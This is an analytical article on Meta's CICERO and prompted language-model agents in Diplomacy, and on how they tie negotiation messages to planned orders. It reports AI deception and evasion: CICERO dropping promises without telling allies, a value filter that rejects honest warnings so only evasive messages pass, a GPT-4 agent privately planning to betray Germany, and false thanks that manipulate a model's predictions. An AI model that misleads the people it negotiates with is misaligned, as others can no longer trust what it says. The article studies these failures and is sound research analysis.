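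A value of 0.003 is near the bottom of the range CICERO uses to predict other players. At the top of that range, 0.3, CICERO could never choose the attack in the middle row, because the attack would need to score 1.17 more than the support and the highest possible score is 1. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a small value so that conversation would shape CICERO's expectations of the other players more than it shaped CICERO's own orders. They wanted CICERO to be free to depart from the move a human would probably make when that move was poor. They say the term still makes CICERO prefer actions that fit its dialogue when several have similar expected scores.

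That is more a tie-breaker than a commitment. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't vary the 0.003 in any of the simulated games they report, so it isn't known whether a stronger link between CICERO's messages and its moves would have lost it points or gained it more reliable allies.

### Thanks for a promise never made

The other players' messages also affect the anchor policy, so they can manipulate it. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which England can convoy an army to Norway or to Belgium. The imitation model assigns a probability of about 94% to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening. Russia, which would much prefer Belgium, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this, but the same model now assigns 85% to Belgium.

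Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model's error is a confusion of cause and effect. In human games, players usually send this kind of thanks only after a real agreement, so the message is good evidence that the other player will make the move. The model has learned the association but can't detect that the agreement is missing. Meta gives a similar example, in which a player tells the agent they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. An agent that simply played the most probable action under the imitation model might leave Paris even if this were a clear blunder.

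Planning counters this by comparing the expected scores of the two convoys. After Russia's message, the Norway convoy has a probability of at most 15%. At 15%, CICERO will still choose it if its expected score is at least about 0.005 higher than the Belgium convoy's. At 1%, the difference must be at least about 0.013. The planner also draws some candidate actions from the self-play model, which takes no dialogue as input, so it can still consider a sensible move that a message has made look unlikely.

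Bakhtin and colleagues say that planning eliminates the weakness. It should certainly stop an opponent from talking CICERO into a serious mistake. But the formula allows a smaller effect, because if the two convoys were worth almost the same, Russia's thanks could still change which one CICERO chooses.

The formula can't distinguish a promise CICERO made from one that Russia invented, since both affect only the anchor probability. Raising the 0.003 would therefore make CICERO keep more of its real promises, but also make false thanks more effective.

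### How an honest message goes stale

Replanning during the conversation helps CICERO coordinate. In its league games, an average of 2.6 support orders per game between CICERO and another player matched a move that the supported unit made. The average fell to 2.1 when Bakhtin and colleagues substituted the orders CICERO would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. This comparison somewhat favours the later orders, because the other players had chosen theirs after talking to CICERO. Human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

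However, a change of plan can leave an earlier message out of date. For example, CICERO might promise to support France's move into Holland with its North Sea fleet. If Germany then writes that Russia is heading for Norway, the planner may decide to send the fleet there instead.

#### Separate machines in fast games

CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, which is a long time in a five-minute negotiation. To keep up, Bakhtin and colleagues used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update CICERO's orders, all working independently. If every incoming message had interrupted all the machines, CICERO might never have finished a message, so only the player a machine was writing to could interrupt it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this made messages "slightly stale" with respect to conversations with other players.

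In the example, the machine for France might be halfway through a second message confirming the support when Germany's news arrives. It would finish the message using the old plan and send it after the orders had changed. The first message was true when CICERO sent it and became a move mismatch later. The second would already contradict CICERO's orders when sent, so it would be both a move mismatch and a plan mismatch. The rule of one intended action doesn't prevent this, because different machines can briefly work from different plans.

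#### No duty to tell France

CICERO isn't required to tell France about the change. A separate model decides when to write and to whom, based on the board and the conversations. It doesn't take CICERO's plan as input, so a new plan alone doesn't prompt a message. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this could make CICERO say too little when its plan calls for a message. They added a rule that makes it write to a player if its first plan of the turn has either of them supporting or convoying the other, or both attacking the same opponent. The rule doesn't prompt a message if CICERO later drops that plan.

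If France writes again, CICERO will answer from the new plan, but the answer may be about something else, and the intent doesn't include an instruction to correct the earlier promise. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a commentary on the CICERO paper, points out that CICERO can state a plan, change it seconds later and continue the conversation without mentioning the change. It also quotes Mike Lewis of the CICERO team as saying that all of CICERO's messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed but doesn't intentionally lie. Whether this excuses a dropped promise is disputed, for example in *We need to talk about Cicero*.

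#### No price on a lost ally

A human player in England's position would weigh gaining Norway against harming the alliance with France. CICERO makes only part of this calculation. Its score estimates come from the board and recent orders, so they may reflect players' tendency to retaliate when attacked. But if CICERO breaks a promise of support by sending its fleet to Norway, the resulting board is the same as if it had never made the promise, so the estimated score is the same too. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considers dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and doesn't model how what it says might affect relationships over the rest of the game.

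This limitation was also one reason the team gave up on deliberate deception. Adam Lerer, another team member, wrote in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". It couldn't estimate how much a particular lie would damage its chances of working with the other player later.

France may be as angry about a promise CICERO made honestly and then dropped as about a lie. If France complains on the next turn, the anchor policy will take the complaint into account and the planner can predict that France will cooperate less, but the fleet will already have moved to Norway.

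## Filtering out messages that contradict or reveal the plan

In the expert ratings, about one in fourteen of the dialogue model's messages didn't fit CICERO's plan. Others made no sense, or could have revealed to a player that CICERO was about to attack. CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game, so even a low error rate would produce several bad messages in each game. Brown and colleagues expected CICERO to lose an ally's trust if it sent a nonsensical message. Such a message could also lead to more nonsense, because the model tends to produce messages that resemble its earlier ones. The researchers therefore put each candidate message through a series of filters before CICERO could send it.

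### Sixteen tests for nonsense

The nonsense filter consists of 16 classifiers. Each takes a candidate message with some of its context, such as the conversation, the board and recent orders, and estimates the probability that the message is nonsense.

Training the classifiers required many bad messages, which Brown and colleagues made by corrupting human ones. They mainly blanked out half of a message, in runs of one to three words, and had a language model fill the gaps. That model had no access to the board or the conversation, so its text was plausible but often wrong. For example, it might turn an offer to support Belgium to Holland into an offer to support Belgium to Burgundy. Each classifier then learned to tell the original messages from one or more kinds of corrupted ones.

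| Corruption used in training | Number of classifiers | Share of candidates each rejected in the league games |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled by a model without the board or conversation | 8 | 9.5% to 19.7% |
| Reasons invented after phrases such as "because" | 1 | 18.8% |
| Whole messages written by a model with very little context | 1 | 18.1% |
| Gaps filled in messages with negations, such as "won't" | 1 | 7.6% |
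| Gaps filled in messages with numbers | 1 | 4.8% |
| Names of powers or places swapped | 3 | 0.8% to 5.5% |
| Earlier messages removed, so that the reply no longer follows | 1 | 1.2% |

Each classifier estimates the probability that a message is nonsense, and the filter rejects the message if any estimate exceeds that classifier's own threshold. No classifier rejected more than a fifth of the candidate messages, but together they rejected 53%. On average, a rejected message failed between three and four of the tests.

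To set the thresholds, Brown and colleagues had experts label messages from 11 games that CICERO played against people during development. They tried random combinations of thresholds on 1,448 of these messages, 348 of which were nonsense. The combination they chose caught 90.2% of the nonsense but flagged 63.19% of all the messages. By these figures, the filter also rejected about 600 of the 1,100 sensible messages, and nonsense fell from 24% of all messages to about 6% of those that passed.

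On a separate set of 362 labelled messages, the filter detected 83% of the nonsense, or about 80 of the 96 nonsense messages. Some drop was likely because Brown and colleagues had fitted the thresholds to the first set. The rejection rate was lower in the league games, at 53% rather than 63%, perhaps because CICERO's messages had improved. In ten league games that an earlier version played, experts marked only 15% of the messages as nonsense.

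Twelve of the 16 classifiers also take CICERO's intent as input. Their training data paired each intent with the human message it came from and with corrupted versions of that message, which often no longer matched the intent. These classifiers can therefore reject some messages for contradicting the plan, although Brown and colleagues don't report how many such messages they caught.

#### Predicting a confused reply

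The dialogue model can also detect nonsense without a separate classifier. If it predicts that the recipient is likely to answer "I don't understand your message", something is probably wrong with the message. The lie score used to clean the training data works the same way, but is based on how likely the recipient is to complain about lying.

In *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) developed a search for replies that are much more likely after bad messages than after good ones. The search found thousands, including "how? you have no fleets" and "you've said that before". They tested 2,805 of these replies on 588 messages that Diplomacy agents had written while playing one another, of which 70 were nonsense. The replies caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages they flagged were nonsense. A classifier trained on labelled examples caught 73%, but only 25% of its flags were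 correct, so it also flagged about 150 good messages.

Checking thousands of replies would also be too slow for a five-minute negotiation. Scoring about 5,300 messages took 200 graphics processors roughly an hour, or more than two minutes of one processor's time per message. Shi and colleagues found that checking a single well-chosen reply could detect nonsense reasonably well with much less computation.

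### The pull towards bland messages

A nonsense filter tends to favour messages that say very little, because a detailed plan for three French armies can be wrong in many places, while "ok" gives a classifier almost nothing to reject. An agent with a strict filter could send mostly short, agreeable messages that don't help players coordinate.

Brown and colleagues looked for this bias by measuring the median length of the messages that survived each classifier at different thresholds, and the share that mentioned numbers or game terms such as "fleet" and "London". They also tested a simpler filter, which rejected any message containing a word with too low a probability under the dialogue model. When they set that filter to catch most of the nonsense, the surviving messages were shorter and less specific. The classifiers trained on swapped names also left fewer specific messages. Most of those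 trained on filled gaps had neither effect.

With all 16 classifiers in use, the median message became 7.3% shorter, but among messages of at least 30 characters, the median length fell by only 1.7%. So the filter mainly increased the share of very short messages.

Length and vocabulary are imperfect measures of whether a message is useful. For example, "I'm still thinking about Belgium and Holland" names two provinces but commits the sender to nothing. Brown and colleagues didn't count how many proposals or commitments the filter removed, though these matter most for coordinating moves.

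One rule stopped CICERO from sending a player a message of fewer than 20 characters if it was the first to that player that turn, or if CICERO's previous message to that player that turn was also that short. The rule rejected 10% of a sample of 1,330 candidate messages from the first 15 league games. Another rule blocked exact repeats of messages CICERO had already sent that turn, which made up 3.8% of the sample.

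The remaining rules rarely applied. A list of about 100 banned words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", blocked messages in which the model invented a life outside the game. Brown and colleagues also compiled their own list of offensive language, because standard detectors would flag ordinary Diplomacy messages such as "Let's attack France". They found some entries by prompting the dialogue model to complete phrases such as "He's such a...". The offensive-language list rejected only four of the 1,330 candidates.

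### Comparing a message with the planned orders

The intent-correspondence filter checks whether a message makes CICERO's planned action look less likely. It uses a model that predicts players' actions from the board and the conversation. The model estimates the probability of CICERO's planned action *a* before the candidate message *m*, and again as if CICERO had sent it:

$$\Delta(m) = P(a \mid s, D + m) - P(a \mid s, D)$$

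Here *s* is the state of the game and *D* is the conversation so far. The filter rejects the message if Δ is below −0.005, a fall of more than half a percentage point.

Suppose that CICERO, playing England, plans to support the French army's move from Belgium to Holland, and the model initially gives the planned action a probability of 0.300. This number and the others in the table are invented.

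| Candidate message to France | Probability afterwards | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll support you into Holland." | 0.600 | +0.300 | Passes |
| "What are you hearing from Italy?" | 0.298 | −0.002 | Passes |
| "Good luck this turn!" | 0.280 | −0.020 | Rejected |
| "I'll support you in Belgium." | 0.050 | −0.250 | Rejected |

The third message, unlike the last, doesn't contradict the plan. It still lowers the probability because people who are about to support another player usually say so, and a friendly message that doesn't mention support is weak evidence that none is coming. The threshold is so tight that this weak evidence is enough to reject the message.

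The messages this filter removes may not be much of a loss. A Diplomacy expert studied those it removed in five games between copies of CICERO. Most weren't clear contradictions, but the expert described them as bad dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the conversations were better without them. The expert also found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO. The filter may therefore partly offset the nonsense filter's bias toward bland messages.

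The test misses some contradictory messages if the threshold applies to a plain difference in probability, as Brown and colleagues' description implies. If an action starts with a probability of 0.004, that probability can't fall by more than 0.004, so even a message that flatly contradicts the action will pass. A surprise attack on an ally could start out this improbable.

The filter also doesn't compare a message with CICERO's earlier promises. If England has dropped its support for France and now plans to send the fleet to Norway, a message saying so would pass because it makes the new plan more probable, but a cheerful message about something else would pass too. CICERO's contradictory messages to Italy about moving to Venice show that the nonsense classifiers could also miss such conflicts, even though most of these classifiers take earlier messages as input.

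#### Thirteen contradictions for 238 sound messages

Brown and colleagues set the threshold using 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. Twenty of the messages contradicted their intents. The filter's scores had an AUC of 78%, meaning that a randomly chosen contradictory message would score worse than a randomly chosen sound one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

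At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and removed 24% of the other messages. (Bakhtin and colleagues give the 24% as a share of all messages, but contradictions are so rare that the two shares are almost equal.) The table converts these rates into numbers of messages.

| | Contradict the plan | Fit the plan | Total | Share that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 20 | 993 | 1,013 | 2.0% |
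| Rejected | 13 | 238 | 251 | 5.2% |
| Passed | 7 | 755 | 762 | 0.9% |

The filter cut the rate of contradictions by more than half, but it rejected 18 sound messages for every contradiction it caught. It was nearly three times as likely to reject a contradictory message as a sound one, but there were 50 times as many sound messages to begin with.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic because Brown and colleagues chose the threshold on the same messages they used to measure the error rates. With only 20 contradictions, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

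The number of contradictions that get through the filter also depends on how many the dialogue model writes. At 128 messages per game, the 0.9% in the table comes to about one contradiction per game. But experts judged that 7% of unfiltered messages didn't fit the plan. If that were the usual rate and the filter made errors at the same rates, 3.4% of the messages that passed would contradict the plan, or about four per game.

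In the league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of the messages CICERO generated. Brown and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected messages were real contradictions or how many contradictions the filter missed.

### Messages that warn the victim

Suppose England instead plans to take Belgium with its North Sea fleet, supported by its fleet in the English Channel. The dialogue model receives these orders as its intent and may generate the message "I'm taking Belgium this turn" to France. Because this message makes the planned attack more probable, the intent-correspondence filter will pass it. France can then keep its army in Belgium and order another unit to support it. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors that you are about to play rock.

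They built a value filter to catch such messages. It works as follows:

1. The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, the planner updates the anchor policy as if CICERO had sent the message.
3. It runs piKL for CICERO and the recipient, to predict how the recipient would respond.
4. It calculates CICERO's expected score if CICERO plays its intended action against that response.
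5. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter rejects the three messages with the lowest scores.
6. CICERO chooses at random among the messages that remain.

A difference of 0.007 is about 5% of an average player's expected score. The factor of 1.1 matters when CICERO is losing. If the worst message gives an expected score of 0.030, another message only has to reach 0.033 for the filter to apply. Brown and colleagues set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When all eight messages have nearly the same score, their order may be mostly noise.

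In the next example, England's attack is worth 0.170 if the French army moves to Holland and 0.150 if it stays in Belgium with support. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| Candidate message to France | Chance that France moves to Holland | CICERO's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you still going to Holland?" | 0.70 | 0.164 | Kept |
| "Germany looks weak this year." | 0.65 | 0.163 | Kept |
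| "Good luck this turn!" | 0.60 | 0.162 | Kept |
| "What are you hearing from Italy?" | 0.60 | 0.162 | Kept |
| "I haven't settled on my orders yet." | 0.50 | 0.160 | Kept |
| "I'd like to have Belgium eventually." | 0.30 | 0.156 | Rejected |
| "You should get out of Belgium." | 0.20 | 0.154 | Rejected |
| "I'm taking Belgium this turn." | 0.05 | 0.151 | Rejected |

The planner doesn't adapt France's predicted orders to the attack England has chosen. If it did, France would defend Belgium in every row, and the scores wouldn't show which messages gave the attack away. A message can change the score only by changing France's predicted orders. Promising France something too good to be true therefore gains England little, because piKL takes France's own interests into account.

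To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared kept and rejected messages in 127 situations where it would apply. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The filter had rejected the message they preferred in the other 38% of these pairs. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the experts had no preference.

Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* lists maximising value as one aim of the filters, but the value filter rejects only the three worst messages. Brown and colleagues designed it this way to avoid major blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. Always choosing the top message would also make the choice more sensitive to small errors in the predicted scores.

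Rejecting three messages doesn't guarantee secrecy either. If five of the eight candidates mention the attack on Belgium, at least two will remain, and CICERO may send one.

#### Consistency without candour

The value filter doesn't penalize lies. If England told France, "I'll support you into Holland", France would be even more likely to leave Belgium, so this message would score higher than any in the table. Only the other filters could block it. The next table shows how two of them would treat three messages while England is planning its attack, assuming the attack is probable enough for the intent-correspondence filter to work.

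| England's message to France | Intent-correspondence filter | Value filter |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm taking Belgium this turn." | Passes | Rejected |
| "I'll support you into Holland." | Rejected | Kept |
| "What are you hearing from Italy?" | Passes | Kept |

The filters remove the first message, which is honest, and the second, which is a lie. Only the message that avoids the subject passes both. CICERO could send many messages like it without contradicting its plan, and France would still have no warning of the attack.

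The value filter therefore works against the decision to base CICERO's messages on its real plan, because it removes some of the honest messages that would hurt CICERO's position most. Measuring how often messages contradict the plan can't detect this, because the removed messages are never sent. Even if every message fits the plan, CICERO may still mislead France by continuing to talk without mentioning the attack.

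### How strict to be, and what to do after a rejection

The right threshold depends on how easily the dialogue model can generate another candidate. If a filter rejects a share *r* of the candidates, the model must write an average of 1/(1 − *r*) to get one through. That is about two at a rejection rate of 53%, and it would be ten at 90%. CICERO can generate several candidates at once, but fast games leave little time for extra attempts.

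The intent-correspondence filter rejects 18 sound messages for each contradiction it catches, which is worthwhile if one contradiction does more harm than 18 extra attempts at writing a message. That seems likely when CICERO could lose an ally over the contradiction and an attempt takes a few seconds. It is less clear near the deadline, when France may need an answer before it can write its orders. Removing the nonsense filters didn't lower CICERO's score in simulated games, but the opponents there responded mainly to the number of messages.

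Longer turns would leave time for stricter filters, but would probably also make mistakes more damaging. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that CICERO's errors went unnoticed partly because players were under time pressure and partly because people make similar errors. In slower games, players usually discuss their plans in more detail. Generating more messages also won't correct a filter that rejects detailed proposals more often than vague replies, because the messages that pass will still be too vague.

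#### Rewriting a rejected message

When CICERO rejects a message, it discards the whole text. If England's message lays out a good plan for attacking Holland but names the wrong province once, an editor could correct the name and keep the plan. CICERO's filters can't guide that edit because they score the whole message without locating the mistake. The corrected message would also have to go through the filters again, since the edit could introduce a new error.

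Rewriting a message to satisfy the value filter would be riskier. An editor designed only to raise the expected score could replace "I'm taking Belgium" with the false promise of support, which scores best. A new message generated from the same intent would at least be based on the orders CICERO plans to give.

#### Saying nothing

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* observes that CICERO can also stop communicating with a player altogether. The model that decides when CICERO writes also predicts whether a player in CICERO's position would send anything more that turn. CICERO must answer an incoming message unless the predicted chance of silence is 75% or more. People had labeled 59 messages as needing a reply or not, and this rule agreed with 92% of their labels.

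An agent that stays silent neither contradicts its plan nor reveals it directly, but other players can still draw conclusions from the silence. *On the Diplomacy AI*, another commentary on CICERO, notes that people write at length to players they want as allies and become curt with those they intend to attack. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, so an agent that often said nothing would stand out among strong players.

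In the first two years of a game, CICERO tries to send every player at least one message at the start of each turn. After that, the only such rule applies to plans that involve cooperation, so a planned attack on France doesn't trigger it. Unless France writes first or the scheduling model prompts a message, CICERO may say nothing to France on the turn it attacks, and an experienced French player could take that silence as a warning.

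## Linking messages to moves in prompted language-model agents

A prompted agent has a list of planned orders, like CICERO's intent, only if the language model writes one. The model retains nothing between calls, so what it writes lasts only as long as the agent's software keeps copying it into the next prompt. If the agent playing England promises France support in one call and chooses its orders in a later one, the later prompt has to include the promise.

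### Orders and messages in one reply

The agents that Mukobi and colleagues built write their draft orders first, then their messages, in the same reply. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the draft orders are already in the text it is continuing when it writes the messages. These orders serve roughly the same purpose as CICERO's intent, although nobody trained the model to base its messages on them.

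A turn with three rounds of messages runs as follows:

1. The software gives the model the board, recent orders, summaries of its conversations in earlier turns and the full text of this turn's messages.
2. The model writes up to 500 words of private reasoning, then its draft orders, then its messages. The prompt tells it that it isn't locked into these orders.
3. The software delivers the messages and builds a prompt for the next round. It leaves out the reasoning and the draft orders.
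4. The orders in the third reply are final.
5. A separate call condenses the turn's conversation into a summary of under 150 words for use in later turns.

An agent can first lose track of a promise between rounds. If England drafts F Nth S A Bel–Hol and tells France exactly that, the next prompt contains the message, and the model can recover the order from it. If England only writes "I'll help you against Germany", the next prompt doesn't include the specific order, and the model has to choose one again.

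Bad intentions are lost in the same way. In one of Mukobi and colleagues' games of standard Diplomacy, GPT-4, playing England, had alliance offers from France and Germany. In its reasoning, it planned to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a possible surprise attack. The next prompt would include England's friendly messages to Germany but not the plan behind them. Unless the model came up with the same plan again, it could end up keeping a promise it had made in bad faith.

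In the last round, the model commits to its orders in the same reply as its messages. If England replies before receiving France's message that its army is staying in Belgium after all, England can't change its support order, which will be void.

Longer-term promises depend on the summaries. Mukobi and colleagues tell the model to record strategy-relevant notes and leave out general sentiments. Their example prompt comes from Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that rewards players for keeping fewer units than they have supply centres. One summary from 1901 includes a specific agreement that Germany would pull its unit back from the Ruhr. The summary for spring 1902 mostly describes players praising one another's commitment to peace.

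The model's wording can also create a promise by accident. In the first turn of another game, Austria wrote to Turkey, "I understand your move towards Bulgaria and I support it." No Austrian unit borders Bulgaria at the start, so Austria could only have meant that it approved of the move. But Turkey could reasonably have expected a support order.

### Talking first and planning afterwards

Duffy and colleagues split the turn into separate calls:

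1. In each round of negotiation, the model receives the board, its goals, its diary, its rating of each other player from ally to enemy, and recent messages. It returns only messages.
2. A summary call then asks for the main agreements and for the model's intent this turn, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it will carry them out.
3. After the negotiations, an order call asks for reasoning followed by orders, which the software checks against the rules.

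In this sequence, the model is not asked for a set of orders before it starts making promises. It has goals and old diary entries, but England can offer France its North Sea fleet before considering what else the fleet might do. CICERO bases its messages on a plan, whereas this model forms its plan partly through the messages it exchanges. That isn't unreasonable, since people also work out their moves by talking, but it means England may not yet have a plan that its first promise could match or contradict.

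The summary call is the closest thing in either design to a list of commitments. It requires the model to state whether it intends to keep its agreements, and it includes a warning that the full negotiation log won't be available when the model chooses its orders. But the template for the order call has a slot for the current round's messages, so some of the original wording may still reach that call. Promises from earlier rounds probably reach it only through the summary or the diary.

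A small change in the summary's wording can spoil a promise. The table uses invented summaries of England's promise to support the French army's move into Holland, where a German army is holding.

| What the summary keeps | A likely English order | Result for France |
|---|---|---|
| "Agreed to support A Bel–Hol with F Nth" | F Nth S A Bel–Hol | The attack succeeds |
| "Agreed to support France in Belgium" | F Nth S A Bel | The support is void and the attack bounces |
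| "Working with France against Germany in Holland" | F Nth–Hol | Both attacks bounce |

In the last two rows, the model may believe that it is keeping its word.

#### The order that is missing from the list

Even if the summary is perfect, England still has to write a valid support order. Duffy and colleagues' prompt lists each unit's possible moves and its possible supports for the player's own units, but not its possible supports for other players' units. They instruct the model to work those out from which units are adjacent. The one order that would keep England's promise is therefore not on the list.

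The more detailed board description in the prompts lists, beside each of a player's own moves, the foreign units that could support it. So France can look up that England's fleet could help it into Holland, while England has to work this out for itself. This makes it easier to ask for help than to give it, which may be one reason models in these games broke most of their promises of support.

A valid order can still be useless. Duffy and colleagues found that only about half of the orders to support a move succeeded. Some failed because an attack cut the support or dislodged the supporting unit, and others because they didn't match any move on the board.

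To reduce errors, Duffy and colleagues replayed a single turn many times with Devstral-Small, a small open model, and varied the prompt. Three changes raised the share of orders that succeeded:

- repeating the list of possible moves in a short form
- explaining support orders, with 12 examples
- removing past orders from the order call

The lesson on support hardly improved the support orders, and most of the gain came from ordinary moves. Removing past orders worked because models tended to be swayed by what they had ordered before. But the removal also took away the most direct record of which players kept their promises last turn, while the model was deciding whether to keep its own promises.

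#### Instructions that compete with promises

The basic order prompt tells the model that its objective is to control 18 supply centres and that "Nothing else will do." It also describes holds as usually wasted. The models held their units too often, so Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive versions of the prompt. The first told the model to support its own attacks before its allies'. The last included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE."

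These prompts greatly changed how the models played. Holds fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of the orders given by Mistral-Small, another small model. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the most aggressive prompt, compared with three out of ten with the basic one. But an instruction not to hold conflicts with a promise to leave an army where it is, and an instruction to help oneself first can conflict with a promise to support another player. Duffy and colleagues don't report whether the aggressive prompts led to more broken promises, but I would be surprised if they had no effect.

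### A negotiator with no planned orders

The prompt for language-model negotiators in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* includes even less of a plan. Its inputs are the phase of the game, the conversation between two players, the last orders carried out and a snapshot of the board, but no planned orders. The model's task is to get the other player to make moves that benefit its own position.

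Such a negotiator can write a convincing promise of support, but the promise is weak evidence of what its side will do. The promise will match the eventual order if the best move is obvious from the board, or if the component that chooses the orders receives the conversation and acts on it.

### Ways to tie a promise to an order

#### Writing from a draft plan

The most direct remedy is to have the model draft its orders before each round and write its messages from them. Mukobi and colleagues' design already does this within a reply. Duffy and colleagues' software would need an extra model call in each round. Both systems would also have to carry the draft into the next round, so that the model revises its plan instead of inventing a new one.

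A draft of its moves gives the model the information it needs to write consistent messages, but the model can still contradict the draft. Even CICERO's dialogue model, which was trained to write messages from intents, sometimes contradicted those intents. A prompted model has only its instructions to keep it consistent, and if the draft includes an attack on Belgium, the model can use that information to write a more convincing lie to France.

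Mukobi and colleagues tried putting the messages before the orders, as one of 11 changes to their prompt. They ran these tests mainly on Claude Instant 1.2, a weaker model, and measured the players' welfare, the validity of their replies and orders, and how often units collided. They didn't measure whether the orders matched the messages, so the experiment can't show whether drafting orders first helps players keep promises.

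#### Keeping a list of commitments

Software can copy an exact record of a promise from one prompt to the next, whereas a summary can make the promise vague. An entry for England might read, "To France: F Nth S A Bel–Hol, provided that France orders A Bel–Hol." England then has no obligation to France if the French army stays in Belgium.

With entries in this form, the software could run some checks without a language model. Each unit can carry out only one order, so the software could detect that England had promised the North Sea fleet to both France and Russia. It could also use the game engine to check whether a promised order is legal before sending the message. Deciding what counts as a promise is harder, as Austria's "I support it" shows.

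Duffy and colleagues' summary call is a looser version of this list, but they didn't compare games with and without it. They did find that orders succeeded less often as prompts grew longer. However, their prompts grew mainly because players had more units to command, which makes the task harder anyway, so adding a few lines for a list may do no harm.

#### Checking the orders before submitting them

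Duffy and colleagues' software already returns invalid orders to the model for another attempt. It could also return valid orders that contradict a listed commitment. The model could then correct a mistake, such as England writing F Nth S A Bel, or confirm a deliberate change, such as England deciding to send the fleet to Norway.

CICERO doesn't check its final orders against its promises either. A check after the last message could correct a mistaken order, but it would come too late for England to warn France about a real change of plan. Checking draft orders before the last round of messages would leave time for England to tell France not to rely on the fleet.

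The check shouldn't force England to keep every promise, because an agent that can't change its mind is easy to exploit. England should be able to break a promise to France if keeping it would mean losing London. Neither Mukobi and colleagues nor Duffy and colleagues tested such a check, so the argument for it is based on the errors it should catch.

#### Using an outside planner

The best evidence for giving a language model a separate planner comes from a much simpler game. *Symbolic Planning and Code Generation for Grounded Dialogue* (Chiu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which two players each see part of the same pattern of dots. They can't see each other's view, and they win if they choose the same dot after talking.

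In Chiu and colleagues' system, GPT-4 turns each message from the partner into a short program that finds the dots the message could refer to. A planner then updates its estimate of which dots both players can see. It picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, or chooses a dot once its estimated chance of success exceeds 80%. Fixed templates put the planner's choice into words, so the message can't differ from the plan.

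With human partners on the hardest version of the game, the system succeeded in 68.8% of 96 games, compared with 55.6% of 117 games for the previous best system and 67.6% of 74 games for pairs of people. The gain over the older system is only about two standard errors, and the two systems also differed in how they read messages, so the planner may not account for the whole gain.

When each system played with a copy of itself, the planner-based one succeeded in 84.0% of games, while GPT-4 without a planner, given two example conversations, succeeded in 19.0%. Chiu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low success rate to excessive agreeableness, because the two copies settled on a dot without checking that both could see it. Diplomacy agents could fail similarly by agreeing to a joint attack before checking that their orders fit together.

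The comparison with Diplomacy is limited because both players in the dot game want the same result, so neither has a reason to lie or to drop an agreement. An agent that wrote from templates would also be a dull negotiator. People wrote a median of four words per message to Chiu and colleagues' system, compared with 14 to another person. A Diplomacy agent that received such short replies would learn little about other players' plans.

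A planner also has to take promises into account. Mukobi and colleagues built "exploiters" to test how easily a hostile player could take advantage of their agents. Each exploiter began as an ordinary GPT-4 agent. After three years, or sooner if the other players were down to ten units, a policy trained on Diplomacy without talking took over its orders. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The policy made the agent stronger, but it doesn't read messages, so no promise from the earlier years could influence its moves.

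Another option is to train the language model on the game. Duffy and colleagues describe *Richelieu* (2024) as an attempt to improve play through self-play. But training an agent only to win gives it no reason to keep its word unless doing so helps it win.

### Plans that succeed only in the model's simulation

Before a prompted agent playing England promises France the fleet, it could use its language model to predict how the turn will go, but the prediction is likely to be too optimistic.

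Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested this in Diplomacy without negotiation. A policy that imitates human players chose one power's orders, and the language model GPT-6-Sol predicted the next board from those orders alone. The policy then chose orders for the predicted board, and so on for ten phases. A plan counted as a success if the power finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

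Across 500 starting positions, 83.6% of the plans succeeded inside the model. When Ni and colleagues replayed the same orders in the real game engine, with opponents who responded to the real board, only 39.8% succeeded. The policy succeeded 65.0% of the time when it chose its orders on the real board from the start.

The replay is a harsh test because the power had to follow orders chosen for a board that had since changed, and any orders that had become illegal did nothing. An agent that replans every turn should see a smaller drop in success. Still, the gap between 83.6% in the simulation and 39.8% in the engine shows that the simulation greatly overestimated the plans' success, largely because of the other players' moves. When GPT-6-Sol also received everyone else's orders, 41.0% of plans succeeded in the simulation and 41.4% in the engine, so the overestimate disappeared even though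 the plans were no better.

If a language-model agent playing England judges its promises by imagining how the turn will go, it may offer France support for an attack that looks safe only because it imagined a passive Germany. If Germany turns out to be less passive, the agent has a reason to break the promise. The game engine would correctly predict the result of any set of orders, but it has to be given those orders, and negotiation provides some of them. Once France has said that its army is going to Holland, England can run that move and its own support through the engine against several possible German replies, and find out which of them would make the promise too harmful to keep.

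## Measuring broken commitments in Diplomacy games

Nobody can tell whether a list of commitments or a final check helps an agent keep its word without counting the promises it breaks. Counting them across thousands of messages takes five steps:

1. Find the commitments in the messages.
2. Turn each one into the order or orders that would keep it.
3. Set aside commitments that were withdrawn or whose condition failed.
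4. Compare the rest with the orders the sender submitted.
5. Divide the number broken by a chosen total.

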